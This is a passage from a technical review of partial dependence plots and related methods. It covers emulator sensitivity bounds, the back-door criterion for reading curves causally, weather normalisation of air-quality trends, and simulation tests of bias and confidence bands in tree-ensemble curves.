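Apart from sampling error, sensitivity indices computed from an emulator are exact for the emulator, but not necessarily for the simulator. Palar and colleagues require an R² above 0.95 before they interpret any index, and leave the remaining uncertainty to future work. For independent inputs, one can calculate how much that threshold protects against error in the indices.

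The best possible prediction without input j has an expected squared error of Tⱼ Var(Y), so an emulator that ignores input j cannot have an R² above 1 − Tⱼ. If such an emulator reaches an R² of 0.95 on new runs, the simulator's true total index for that input is at most 0.05, apart from sampling error in R². This bound is useful for inputs that a sparse regression drops.

For inputs that the emulator does use, the guarantee is much looser. Let T̂ⱼ be the emulator's value for the total index, expressed as a share of the simulator's variance. The emulator's error can at worst fall entirely on the part of the function that involves Xⱼ, which gives

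|√Tⱼ − √T̂ⱼ| ≤ √(1 − R²)

If the true total index is 0.10 and the emulator's R² is 0.95, the estimated index could fall between about 0.01 and 0.29. With an R² of 0.99, the range is still 0.05 to 0.17. These are worst cases, and errors spread over many inputs distort each index less. The same inequality holds for the first-order index. A good emulator therefore usually ranks the leading inputs correctly, but it may misorder inputs with small indices.

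Analysts can estimate the uncertainty in the sensitivity indices by refitting the emulator to resampled sets of simulator runs and recomputing the indices each time. With a Gaussian process, they can instead draw many surfaces consistent with the runs and compute the indices for each. Saves and colleagues compare explanations from different emulators with one another and with the simulator, and use the disagreements to decide where to run the simulator next.

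Resampling cannot reveal a term that the emulator's formula leaves out. The ozone polynomial that Kelly and colleagues print contains products of NOx and ammonia but none of NOx and VOC, so any index for the interaction of NOx with VOC would be zero in every refit, even if the two interact in CMAQ. Four simulator runs are enough to test for this interaction, combining low and high NOx with low and high VOC while everything else stays fixed. An emulator without the product term predicts the same effect of NOx at both levels of VOC, so a clear difference between the two effects in the simulator would show that the emulator omits a real interaction.

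## When a response surface shows a causal effect

An analyst who doubts an emulator can rerun the simulator, but nobody can rerun the atmosphere, so anyone who reads a curve from field data as the effect of a change needs an argument for doing so. Zhao and Hastie found a starting point in what they call a curious coincidence. Friedman's formula for partial dependence is identical to one that Pearl had published in 1993 for calculating causal effects from observations. Write X for the plotted input, s for its chosen value and C for the other inputs. Pearl's formula, known as back-door adjustment, is

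E[Y | do(X = s)] = E_C( E[Y | X = s, C] )

The inner expectation is the conditional mean surface, and the outer one averages it over C. If a fitted model replaces the conditional mean, the right-hand side becomes PD(s).

A policymaker wants to know the left-hand side, but it equals the right-hand side only if C meets the back-door criterion. A program will draw the PD curve even if C does not meet this criterion.

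### The back-door criterion

The back-door criterion uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from X to Y begins with an arrow into X, and it can make X and Y vary together even if X has no effect on Y.

Whether a path carries an association depends on the variables along it. Schrodt, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing causal inference in ecology*, define the three that matter most:

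- A confounder is a common cause of input and response (X ← Z → Y). Holding it fixed blocks the path.
- A mediator lies between them (X → Z → Y). Holding it fixed blocks the path too, and so removes part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure.
- A collider is a common effect of two variables (X → Z ← Y). It blocks the path if the analyst leaves it alone, and holding it fixed opens the path.

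The collider is the least intuitive case. Suppose ozone and dust are unrelated, and a station sounds an alarm whenever either is high. Any hour with an alarm and low ozone must have high dust, so ozone and dust are negatively associated among the hours with an alarm.

A set of inputs C meets the back-door criterion if X affects nothing in C, directly or through other variables, and C blocks every back-door path between X and Y. Zhao and Hastie give an example in which the obvious choice of C, a common cause of X and Y, is not enough. The common cause A creates the path X ← A → Y. A also has two causes of its own, B, which affects X, and D, which affects Y. They create a second path, X ← B → A ← D → Y. Holding A fixed blocks the first path but opens the second, because A is a collider on the second path. The analyst therefore has to hold either B or D fixed along with A.

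### Five premises

The argument from a PD curve to a causal effect has five premises:

1. The model is close to the conditional mean wherever the calculation queries it.
2. The data cover the combinations of inputs that the calculation needs.
3. The plotted input is something that somebody could change.
4. The other inputs block every back-door path.
5. The plotted input affects none of the other inputs.

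If all five hold, the curve shows the average outcome of setting the input to each value.

Critics of the accuracy premise can point out that good models disagree. Zhao and Hastie fitted three tree ensembles to data on 398 car models, and the PD curves for the effect of acceleration on fuel economy disagreed on the direction of the trend. An analyst can respond by simulating data with a known effect and checking whether the procedure recovers it. Dassen did this with random forests in *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, with 20 runs for each combination of three noise levels and three sample sizes. When the forest included a third variable that affected both input and response, the PD curves matched the true effect fairly well, but they were too flat at the ends of the range, where data were sparse.

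Coverage fails when inputs are strongly correlated, as earlier sections showed. Zhao lists coverage, under the name positivity or overlap, among the conditions for a causal reading. It requires that every value of the plotted input have some chance of occurring at each combination of the other inputs. The usual remedy is to estimate the effect of a smaller change, which leaves the effect of large changes unanswered. For example, lowering NO2 by 10 percent in every record rarely moves records outside the range of the data, whereas setting NO2 to 2 ppb everywhere often does.

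Even when somebody could change an input, as with a pollutant, the effect may depend on how they change it. For example, two measures that lower NO2 equally may change CO and VOC by different amounts. A causal reading therefore also needs the assumption that statisticians call consistency, which is that the outcome seen when X happens to equal s is also the outcome when someone sets X to s. The analyst can address this problem by naming the measure and changing all the inputs that it would change, but this does not work for latitude, which no measure can change.

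### Hidden common causes

The objection to the fourth premise is that an unmeasured cause leaves no trace in the table. Let U be the stagnation of the air, X the concentration of one pollutant and Y that of another, and suppose that X has no effect on Y:

X = U + noise
Y = 2U + noise

U and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 2 and the variance of X is 2, so a model of Y fitted on X has a slope of 1. Its PD curve rises by 1 for every unit of X, although the true effect of X on Y is 0. Adding records would only make the estimate of this slope more precise. Held-out records would show the same slope, because stagnation links the two pollutants in those records too.

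Adjusting for an imperfect measurement of the hidden cause removes only part of the bias. If the analyst adds to the model a measurement of stagnation whose error has variance 1, the slope on X falls from 1 to 2/3. If the error has variance 0.1, the slope falls to 1/6. Wind speed at a distant airport is one such imperfect measurement of stagnation.

Schrodt and colleagues describe a case in which ecologists used random forests to predict the degradation of reefs around Pacific islands. Fishing intensity and sea temperature were both strong predictors. The model located the reefs at risk but could not show which stressor had caused the decline. Schrodt and colleagues also cite Nichols and Cooch, who think ecologists overstate the divide between prediction and causation. Nichols and Cooch argue that predictive models can come close to causal answers with suitable methods and either long records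 or natural experiments. Schrodt and colleagues accept this only for studies designed with that aim, and ordinary predictive studies rarely are.

An analyst who suspects a hidden cause U can calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the whole observed slope of Y on X. In a linear model, the error in the slope from omitting U is the effect of U on Y multiplied by the slope of U on X, which in the example is 2 × ½ = 1. If the observed slope is 1, the analyst can consider whether any plausible omitted variable would give a product that large.

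Another option is an instrumental variable, which affects X, affects Y only through X, and shares no cause with Y. Suppose part of the noise in X comes from a factory that emits only this pollutant and whose output varies for reasons unrelated to the weather. Dividing the covariance of that output with Y by its covariance with X gives the effect. The covariance with Y is zero here, so the estimate is 0, which is correct even though nobody measured U. Such variables are hard to find. Marzban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression-based Causal Inference in Meteorology (II)*, obtained different estimates from different instruments in the same meteorological data, and needed meteorological knowledge to choose between them.

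### Direct and total effects

The fifth premise determines which of the three curves from the section on correlated inputs is correct. The model there was f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose f is also the true conditional mean of the response. Between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, PD rises by 2, ALE by 3.6 and the M-plot by 6.8.

If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₁ does not change x₂. The average of x₂ stays at 0 and the response rises by 2, as PD predicts. PD is also right if a third variable causes both inputs, because including x₂ in the model blocks the path through that variable. In both cases, the M-plot's extra 4.8 is confounding.

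If x₁ causes x₂, moving x₁ to 2 raises the average of x₂ to 1.6. The response changes by

2 + 1.6 + 2 × 1.6 = 6.8

and the M-plot is right. Causal researchers call this the total effect. PD still gives 2, which is the direct effect, the part that remains when x₂ stays as it was. ALE adds up the direct effects of many small steps and lets x₂ catch up between them, which gives 3.6. The other 3.2 of the total reaches the response through x₂.

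All of these causal structures can produce exactly the same joint distribution, so no test on the data can distinguish them. Inputs can also be causally related without being correlated, as an example of Zhao's shows. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the model's prediction be X₂. The PD curve for X₁ is flat. But X₂ may be the product of X₁ and another random sign, in which case flipping X₁ flips the prediction for every record. The data would have the same distribution in either case.

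Environmental data contain many mediators. Schrodt and colleagues cite a study of mammals in sub-Saharan Africa in which agricultural expansion reduced diversity mainly by fragmenting forests and had only a weak direct effect. If a random forest had both farmland and forest fragmentation as inputs, its PD curve for farmland should show mostly the weak direct effect. A planner deciding whether to allow more farms needs the total effect. One solution is to refit the model without fragmentation, though this lowers predictive accuracy somewhat.

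Dassen simulated two such cases. In the first, X affected Y only through Z, so intervening on X raised Y, although an ideal PD curve would have been flat. The forests' curves were much too shallow, and in four of the nine settings they sloped downwards, which Dassen could not explain. In the second, X affected Y both directly and through Z, and the curves rose but severely understated the effect of X.

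### Colliders, effects of the response and proxies

Adding inputs can raise a model's accuracy and spoil its causal reading at the same time. Let X and Y be independent with variance 1, and let W = X + Y + noise, with noise of variance 1. A model of Y that uses X alone explains nothing and has a flat curve, which is correct. With W added, the conditional mean becomes

E[Y | X, W] = (W − X)/2

The model now explains half the variance of Y, and its PD curve for X has a slope of −½. For a given W, a higher X leaves less of W to come from Y, so X and Y move in opposite directions although neither affects the other.

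Including an input that is an effect of the response distorts the plotted relationship, even if the plotted input affects it only through the response. Let Y = X + noise and W = Y + noise, where X and the two independent noise terms each have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1. Adding W to a regression of Y on X raises the explained share of the variance from 50 to 75 percent but cuts the slope on X to ½. Ozone models that include NO2 run this risk because ozone reacts with NO to produce NO2.

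In the extreme case, the plotted input is an effect of the response, as in the example of the teacher who estimates hours of study from grades.

Proxies predict the response because they carry information about its causes. Zhao illustrates them with a television forecaster who reads out the results of a weather model. A child who sees the rain arrive as announced might think the forecaster caused it, and neither PD nor ALE can separate the forecaster's contribution from the model's. In air-quality models, hour of day and weekday are proxies for traffic and heating. Setting every record to Sunday gives a reasonable picture of weekend air quality, but relabelling a Wednesday as a Sunday would not reduce that day's traffic.

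### Air pollution and house prices in Boston

Zhao and Hastie examined whether NOx causes lower median house prices in 506 districts around Boston, using the same data in which Goldstein and colleagues examined the age of houses. The other inputs included crime, rooms per dwelling, distance to employment centres and the share of poorer residents. Zhao and Hastie assumed that NOx affects none of these inputs and that together they block every back-door path. They describe these assumptions as subjective judgments.

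They fitted a random forest, boosted trees and Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a sum of small trees that also gives uncertainty bands. The PD curves were largely flat up to a NOx concentration of about 0.67 parts per 10 million and then dropped, though the BART curve was erratic between 0.6 and 0.7. The random forest's ICE curves all dropped at about the same place, so the effect did not seem to depend on the other inputs. The economists who assembled the data in 1978 had assumed that the value people place on a house changes smoothly with air quality.

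Agreement among the three ensembles is evidence that the drop is in the data, but not evidence against confounding, because all three used the same table. If the most polluted districts shared an unrecorded disadvantage, each ensemble would probably show the same drop, and Zhao and Hastie leave that possibility open. The assumption that NOx affects no other input may also be wrong, since dirty air may influence who chooses to live in a district. The curves would then omit any part of the effect that works through the share of poorer residents.

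Distance to employment centres shows total and direct effects with opposite signs. In the raw data, houses further out cost more. Zhao and Hastie interpret this as the total effect, since location is unlikely to be a result of the other variables. The ICE curves, which represent the direct effect, slope the other way. Among otherwise similar districts, houses nearer the centres cost more, though the difference is substantial only very close to them.

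### Causal Dependence Plots

An analyst can also model a mediator instead of dropping it. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, NeurIPS 2024) pairs the predictive model with a causal model of its inputs. For each record and grid value, the method sets the plotted input to that value and uses the causal model to recalculate every input that depends on it, keeping the record's own noise terms. It then runs the predictive model on these inputs. Averaging the predictions over the records at each grid value gives a total dependence plot.

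PD leaves out the recalculation. The three researchers prove that PD and ICE curves are therefore identical to plots of the natural direct effect of the input on the prediction, for any model and data. The theorem applies to the model's output and does not guarantee anything about the real response.

Their main example has equations for parental income P, school funding F and a graduate's starting salary S:

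F = 2P³ + noise
S = F − P² + noise

Raising income P from 0 to 1 raises funding by 2 and salary by 2 − 1 = 1. If funding stays fixed, salary falls by 1. For a random forest fitted to simulated data, the total dependence curve rose clearly, close to the true total effect. The PD curve rose weakly, although the true direct effect is negative. Income almost determines funding in these data, so the forest had little information to separate their effects.

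In a second example, a neural network predicted the level of one signalling protein in human cells from the levels of others. PD, ALE and SHAP showed the prediction falling as the level of a protein called PKA rose. The total dependence plot, which used a published causal graph of the proteins, showed the prediction rising with PKA.

The method can also trace the effect of a variable that the predictive model does not contain. For ozone, a causal model could estimate how traffic volume changes NO2, CO and VOC, and the forest could then predict ozone from all three changed concentrations. This is much closer to a policy than lowering NO2 alone. However, it requires an equation for each pollutant, and a wrong causal model produces a misleading plot. When several causal graphs are plausible, the analyst can plot the range of curves they imply.

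### Weather normalisation

Air-quality scientists routinely use PD under the name weather normalisation, which tries to separate the effects of emissions on pollution from those of the weather. In *Random forest meteorological normalisation models for Swiss PM10 trend analysis*, Grange, Carslaw and colleagues (2018) fitted a forest to daily concentrations of particulate matter (PM10) at each of 31 Swiss sites. The inputs were weather variables, the day of the week, the day of the year and the date, counted in seconds since 1970. To normalise a day, they kept its date, drew the other inputs at random from the record 1,000 times and averaged the predictions. This is PD on the date, with random draws in place of the full table.

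Suppose windy weather halves a street's NOx, half of all weeks are windy, and a policy cuts emissions by 30 percent. A calm week before the policy has 100 µg/m³ and a windy week after it has 35, so NOx appears to fall by 65 percent. Averaged over both kinds of weather, NOx falls from 75 to 52.5 µg/m³, or 30 percent.

Several of the premises nearly hold. Weather is the main confounder, and stations record it. Emission controls hardly change the wind, so the other inputs are not mediators. Most kinds of weather recur every year, so coverage is good. The premise that the input can be changed is weak, because nobody can set the date. The date is a proxy for everything outside the model's inputs that altered concentrations over the years, including rules, traffic growth and pollution from abroad.

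The Swiss models explained 54 to 71 percent of the variance. Normalised PM10 fell significantly at all but two sites. It fell faster than the raw measurements at every type of site except rural motorways, so the weather had apparently hidden part of the decline.

Grange and Carslaw (2018), in *Using meteorological normalisation to detect interventions in air quality time series*, checked the method against changes of known size. In August 2006 a new limit cut the sulphur content of fuel on ships using the port of Dover by an estimated 44 percent. Normalised sulphur dioxide beside the port fell from 48 to 26 µg/m³, which they report as 45 percent. In 2010 a further limit cut the sulphur content by 33 percent, and sulphur dioxide fell by 32 percent. The match is impressive because the model did not use the fuel figures. However, Grange and Carslaw remark that the second match is closer than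 expected, because the 2010 rule applied only to ships at berth.

At Marylebone Road in London, the date curve was harder to interpret. Normalised NO2 rose rapidly between July 2002 and July 2003, while total NOx did not change. The city introduced its congestion charge in the middle of that period. Grange and Carslaw attribute the rise to filters fitted to buses as part of the same programme, which converted NO in the exhaust to NO2. They support this with a separate estimate of directly emitted NO2, calculated from ozone, NO2 and NOx. They used the normalised curve to date the change and knowledge of the bus fleet to explain it.

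The accuracy premise can fail for short interventions. In *Rethinking machine learning weather normalisation*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test with a known answer, using hourly NOx data from Marylebone Road and a quieter London site, North Kensington. They normalised both series and replaced the busy road's values with the quieter site's for a chosen period, as if a policy had removed the road's entire excess. Then they put the weather effects back and normalised the result again. An ideal method would have returned the constructed series. For one-week interventions, the standard method underestimated the reduction by up to 42 percent. Other tree ensembles gave consistent results.

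Tree models can underestimate the effect of a short policy because they pool neighbouring dates. If NOx is 100 µg/m³ in normal weeks and 60 in the policy week, a leaf that combines the policy week with one normal week predicts 80, which halves the estimated reduction. For a six-month policy, pooling mainly affects dates near the start and end, so it hardly changes the estimate.

Dai and colleagues propose a variant that keeps the observation. The model predicts NOx for the hour's actual weather with average emissions, and again with both weather and emissions averaged. The ratio of the first prediction to the second measures the influence of the weather, and the method divides the observation by this ratio. If the weather in some hour cuts concentrations to 60 percent of the average, an observed 30 µg/m³ becomes 50. In the constructed cases, this removed more than 90 percent of the bias.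 The effects of anything else unusual in the same week also stay in the series, so a user would have to rule them out separately.

For the first week of London's 2020 lockdown, the standard method gave a NOx reduction about 17 percent smaller than the variant did. The gap was about 10 percent over a month and insignificant after three months. The lockdown's true effect is unknown, so this comparison shows only that the methods differ. The evidence for preferring the variant comes from the constructed test, although the policy in that test, which removes a road's whole excess overnight, is an extreme case.

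Removing the effect of weather from pollution data does not remove the effects of other things that change over time. To account for these when evaluating London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, which charges drivers of older, dirtier vehicles, Tong, Dai and colleagues (2025) used synthetic controls in *Further improvement in London's air quality*. For each part of London, they built a weighted combination of sites elsewhere in the United Kingdom to match London's normalised pollution before the policy. Pollution in this control after the policy began is an estimate of what London's would have been without the zone. In the three months after the zone opened in April 2019, NO2 at central roadside sites was 19.6 percent, or about 13.3 µg/m³, below the control.

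They found no detectable effect from expanding the zone to the whole city in 2023. By then only 7.4 percent of vehicles failed the standard, compared with 39 percent in central London just before the 2019 launch. Owners had already replaced many cars, so a rule may change emissions before it takes effect.

In other evaluations of the 2019 zone, the estimated fall in NO2 ranged from 1.6 to 34 percent, over somewhat different periods. The 34 percent estimate came from the Greater London Authority, which used 2017 as its baseline and so probably included the effect of an earlier charge on polluting vehicles. The choice of comparison changed the estimate far more than the flaw that Dai and colleagues found would have over three months.

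### Methods that estimate the effect directly

A random forest is trained to predict the response accurately, and the effect of one input may contribute little to that accuracy. Several newer methods estimate the effect directly. Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, fits one model that predicts Y from the other inputs C and another that predicts X from C. It subtracts each prediction from the observed value, using models fitted without that record, and regresses the residuals of Y on the residuals of X. In the basic version, the slope is the estimated effect, which the method assumes is the same for all records.

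The second model makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the first. In the earlier example, X = U + noise and Y = 2U + noise. If the analyst now measures U exactly, but both models recover only 90 percent of the dependence on it, subtracting 1.8U from Y leaves 0.2U. Regressing that remainder on X gives a false effect of 0.1. Double machine learning also subtracts 0.9U from X, leaving 0.1U. The two errors multiply, so the remainders have a covariance of 0.02 and the false effect shrinks to about 0.02.

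Causal forests, introduced by Stefan Wager and Susan Athey, estimate an effect for each combination of inputs. Their trees split the data to separate records with different effects, rather than different responses as in an ordinary tree. The method uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects within the leaves, so the same noise does not influence both.

Meta-learners combine ordinary prediction models, and ecologists have a substantial test of them. Jackson, Snäll and colleagues, in *Towards causal predictions of site-level treatment effects for applied ecology*, compared three on the question of how clearcutting and replanting changes soil carbon in Swedish pine forests:

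- The S-learner fits a single model with the treatment as one input among many, then predicts each plot with and without treatment. The difference is the gap between two points on an ICE curve.
- The T-learner fits one model to treated plots and another to untreated plots, and subtracts their predictions.
- The X-learner starts with the same two models and uses each to fill in the outcome that a plot in the other group did not have. It then models the resulting differences and combines them with weights based on each plot's probability of treatment.

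Field data never contain the true effect of cutting on a plot, because each plot is either cut or left alone. Jackson and colleagues used a forestry simulator to grow 1,806 real inventory plots until 2100, both with and without cutting. They then ran 4,050 virtual studies, each using only one outcome per plot, with samples of 62 to 1,000 plots and various biases in which plots were cut.

The S-learner did worst overall and shrank the effects towards zero, even when treatment was random, so confounding cannot be the reason. A random forest considers only some of the inputs at each split, and many trees split on stronger predictors, such as initial soil carbon, instead of a treatment with a modest effect. A small effect on a forest's PD curve may reflect the same shrinkage. The X-learner had the smallest errors, while the T-learner's estimates usually correlated best with the true effects.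 With the smallest samples, the T-learner lost its advantage because it splits the data.

Jackson and colleagues caution that they imposed only weak selection bias, which probably explains why it mattered least of the features they varied. Their treatment also had just two levels, whereas NOx varies continuously, and they did not test double machine learning or causal forests. All three methods had larger errors when the virtual ecologists lacked data on initial soil carbon.

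## Errors in the curve: limited data, irrelevant predictors and rival models

Jackson and colleagues could measure their learners' errors because a forestry simulator supplied the true effect of cutting each plot. Statisticians test PD curves similarly. They choose a function, generate noisy records from it, fit a model to the records and compare the model's PD curve with the function's own. In field data the function is the unknown conditional mean surface, so these tests are the main evidence on how far a published curve is likely to be from the truth.

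### Bias, variance and Monte Carlo error

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) treats the PD curve of a fitted model as an estimate of the PD curve of the true conditional mean. Suppose the true curve is at 40 ppb of ozone when NO2 is 30 ppb. Five groups each collect a separate sample of hours under the same conditions, fit a random forest and get 42, 43, 44, 45 and 46 ppb. The average is 44, so the method has a bias of 4 ppb, and the five values have a variance of 2. The average squared error is 4² + 2 = 18. A group that knows only its own value cannot separate the bias from the variance.

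A finite table adds Monte Carlo error, because PD averages predictions over the records at hand instead of over every combination of the other inputs that could occur. If those n records played no part in the fitting, the expected squared error of the curve at a value s is

bias² + variance between fitted models + (variance of the ICE curves at s) / n

In the ozone function from earlier sections, f(N, V) = 40 + 0.05 N (V − 20), the ICE curves at N = 20 are at 30 ppb for half the hours and 50 ppb for the other half. Their standard deviation is 10 ppb, so an average over 100 independent hours has a standard error of 1 ppb. Most of this error shifts the whole curve up or down. If the analyst first centres each ICE curve by subtracting its average over N = 10 and N = 20, the values at N = 20 become −2.5 and +2.5 ppb, and the standard error falls to 0.25 ppb. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026)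 show in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that only interactions contribute to the Monte Carlo error of a centred curve, so this error is zero for an input with no interactions in the model.

Variation between fitted models is usually much larger than Monte Carlo error. Heiß and colleagues fitted XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, to 1,250 records from a known function and repeated this on 30 fresh samples. For an input that interacts with another, the PD curves of the tuned models had a total variance of 0.0217, of which Monte Carlo error made up 0.0008. A band that reflected Monte Carlo error alone would have been about a fifth as wide as one that also reflected variation between models.

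The curve's bias equals the model's bias averaged over the other inputs. A forest that predicts too much ozone on cool days and too little on hot ones can have an accurate PD curve for NO2 because these errors can cancel. When inputs are correlated, however, the average includes artificial records in regions without data, where the model's bias may be large and all in one direction.

Analysts also disagree about whether to compute the curve on the training records or on held-out ones. Averaging over training records could in theory add bias, but Heiß and colleagues found this bias negligible, even for deliberately overfitted models. The training records gave better curves than a smaller held-out set because there were more of them. A third option is to fit the model to four fifths of the data, compute the curve on the remaining fifth, and average the curves from all five splits. This usually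 gave the lowest variance, and it helped the overfitted models most.

### Confidence bands from refitting

The easiest confidence band to draw uses one fitted model and the spread of its ICE curves. At each grid value, the analyst divides the standard deviation of the ICE curves by √n to get a standard error, then extends the band about two standard errors either side of the average. With 8,760 hourly records and a standard deviation of 10 ppb, the band extends only about 0.2 ppb each way. It shows how much the curve would change if the analyst averaged the same model over another set of hours, but not how much it would change if the analyst refitted the model to other data.

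Some models estimate their own uncertainty, but bands based on those estimates can be too narrow. Molnar and colleagues tested bands from a linear regression and a Gaussian process, which account for uncertainty in the fit but ignore the Monte Carlo error. Nominal 95 percent bands contained the target curve only 34 or 35 percent of the time for the linear model, even though its formula was correct, and 66 to 71 percent of the time for the Gaussian process.

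Refitting accounts for both kinds of variation. In the procedure that Molnar and colleagues propose, the analyst draws 63.2 percent of the records at random, fits the model to them and computes its PD curve on the rest. After about 15 repetitions, the average of the curves is the estimate. If the 15 curves have variance s² at some grid value, the usual variance of their average would be s²/15, but that formula assumes independent curves. Any two of these training sets share about 63 percent of their records, so the curves resemble each other more than curves from separate samples would. To compensate, Molnar and colleagues borrow a correction that Nadeau and Bengio devised for estimates of prediction error:

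variance = (1/m + n₂/n₁) s²

where m is the number of refits and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records used for fitting and for computing the curve. With 15 refits, the factor in brackets rises from 0.07 to 0.65, which makes the band about three times as wide.

Tests of the bands used two invented functions with linear models, single trees and random forests, and repeated each experiment 10,000 times. The 95 percent bands contained the target only 33 to 59 percent of the time without the correction, and 80 to 98 percent with it. Bands from fresh samples reached 95 percent coverage, but an analyst with one dataset cannot draw fresh samples. Using more than about 20 refits hardly narrowed the bands further and worsened their coverage, because the extra refits reuse the same data.

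For hourly measurements, even the corrected bands are probably too narrow. A random draw of hours leaves most hours with a neighbouring hour in the training set, so the refitted models differ less than models fitted to different years would. Drawing whole weeks or whole stations should give a more realistic band.

The target in these experiments was the method's average curve over many samples, not the true curve. A band from refits therefore leaves out bias, which can be large. In another test, Heiß and colleagues generated data from x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ with normal inputs and a correlation of 0.9. The true PD curve for x₁ is a straight line of slope 1. With 10,000 records, the PD curves of tuned XGBoost models varied between samples by about 0.07 but lay about 0.42 from the true line on average. Bias made up 98 percent of the squared error, so a band from refits would have been narrow and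 would mostly have missed the true line. Increasing the sample from 1,250 to 10,000 records reduced the bias by only about a fifth.

A model built from smooth curves and smooth two-input surfaces had a squared error of 0.002 on the same 10,000 records, compared with 0.18 for XGBoost. Its form suited the function, so it could presumably extend the right shape into corners of the input space that had no data, where trees predict an average of distant records.

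### Irrelevant predictors

An input that has no effect on the response can still get a sloping PD curve by chance. In *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) generated 100 records with ten independent inputs, the first of which had no effect. They warn that a single random forest may show an effect for such an input, and that averaging over several refits could cancel it out. False effects also become more likely as more inputs are tested. If an analyst tests 50 irrelevant inputs at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one apparently significant result is 92 percent.

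An irrelevant input that is correlated with a relevant one gets a slope that does not average out. Suppose ozone is 60 ppb in hours with low NO2 and 30 ppb in hours with high NO2, each half of the total, and CO has no effect. CO is low in 90 percent of the low-NO2 hours and high in 90 percent of the high-NO2 hours. A random forest with these two inputs offers only one of them at each cut. Half the trees start with NO2 and separate the hours perfectly. The other half have to start with CO, and their two leaves average 57 and 33 ppb. If the trees have only one cut each, the PD curves fall as follows between low and high values:

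| | NO2 | CO |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 30 ppb | 0 ppb |
| Trees that cut on NO2 | 30 ppb | 0 ppb |
| Trees that cut on CO | 0 ppb | 24 ppb |
| Forest | 15 ppb | 12 ppb |

The data are sufficient to distinguish the two predictors, because NO2 and CO disagree in 10 percent of the hours, and in those hours ozone follows NO2. Of the two, only a cut on NO2 sorts these hours correctly. Deeper trees correct part of the error, because a later cut on NO2 can separate the hours that a cut on CO left mixed, until the leaves reach their minimum size. Offering every input at every cut would remove the slope on CO in this example, but it would also make the trees more alike.

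A slope on CO can be correct. If the NO2 instrument is imprecise, CO carries extra information about the true NO2 level, so the conditional mean given both readings depends on CO.

Dassen's simulations separate the effect of correlation from that of irrelevance. When a forest included a third variable unrelated to both the plotted input and the response, its PD curves matched the true effect well. Errors arose when the plotted input was irrelevant once a correlated variable was in the model. Trees forced to split on the plotted input as a stand-in for the correlated variable can explain the positive slopes Dassen found, but not the negative ones.

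### Flat ends

PD curves from tree ensembles also tend to flatten at the ends of an input's range. Suppose ozone rises by 1 ppb per °C, and a tree's hottest leaf contains one hourly observation at each degree from 31 to 35 °C. The leaf predicts their average, which is right at 33 °C but 2 ppb too low at 35 °C. In the middle of the range, the trees split at different temperatures, so one tree's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. At the highest temperature, every tree averages in cooler hours, so all the trees underestimate ozone. Hot hours are also rare, so the leaves there span a wider range of temperatures, which makes the errors larger. A curve that levels off above 33 °C may therefore be caused by the algorithm rather than by ozone chemistry.

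Correlated inputs can further distort the ends of a PD curve. Parr and Wilson (2020), in *Partial Dependence through Stratification*, simulated the body weights of 2,000 people, with weight rising by 10 pounds per inch of height and by 40 pounds in pregnancy. A tuned random forest explained 99.9 percent of the variance in records left out of its trees, but its PD curve for height had a kink at the height of the tallest woman. Beyond that height, the calculation included predictions for pregnant people taller than any woman in the data, and those predictions fell as height increased.

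### Simulated species richness

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2021) ran a fuller test of irrelevant predictors in the ecology paper *Study becomes insight*. They simulated species richness on a map of an imaginary world with about 64,000 cells. Richness depended on temperature, rainfall and fire frequency, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It peaked at intermediate temperatures, rose with rainfall along an S-shaped curve and fell with fire frequency along a reversed S-shaped curve, with random noise added. Two more variables had no effect on richness. One increased steadily from west to east, and the other was partly correlated with the three real drivers.

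Yu and colleagues fitted random forests and boosted trees to samples of 100 to 5,500 cells, drawing 100 samples of each size. To compare each PD curve with the true one they used Kendall's tau, which checks whether pairs of points come in the same order on both curves. It is 1 if every pair agrees, −1 if every pair is reversed and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Removing the two spurious variables improved the PD curves considerably:

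| Driver | Weight | Tau with spurious variables | Tau without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rainfall | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Fire frequency | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Fire had the smallest real effect, and its curve did not resemble the true effect until the spurious variables were removed. Larger samples helped little while those variables stayed in the model. Once they were removed, accuracy improved with sample size up to about 2,000 records and then levelled off.

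The spurious variables also distorted permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures how much accuracy the model loses, so that it ranked the drivers in the wrong order. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives a likely reason. Shuffling correlated inputs puts considerable weight on predictions outside the data, as PD does.

Forced cuts cannot be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues found similar problems with boosted trees, which in their basic form consider every input at each cut. The algorithm may sometimes choose a spurious variable because it separates the data in fewer cuts. Richness peaks at intermediate temperatures, so isolating the richest cells takes two cuts on temperature, and one cut on a correlated variable might do nearly as well.

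Yu and colleagues advise including only variables with a clear causal effect on the response. This is harder with field data than in their simulation, where they knew which variables were spurious. In field data, a variable that looks irrelevant may be a confounder, and dropping it would add bias. Kendall's tau does not measure size, so a curve with the right shape but a tenth of the true height would score 1.

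PD was generally more accurate than ALE in this test, whereas Heiß and colleagues found the opposite for XGBoost at a correlation of 0.9. With 10,000 records, the squared error of each curve against its own true curve was 0.005 for ALE and 0.18 for PD. The two results are compatible because ALE reduces the bias from extrapolation but is more sensitive to noise. On independent inputs, the variance between samples was about 12 times as large for the ALE curves of overfitted XGBoost models as for their PD curves. Yu and colleagues had weaker correlations and smaller samples, and their order-based measure penalises every small wiggle.

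### Filling in missing values

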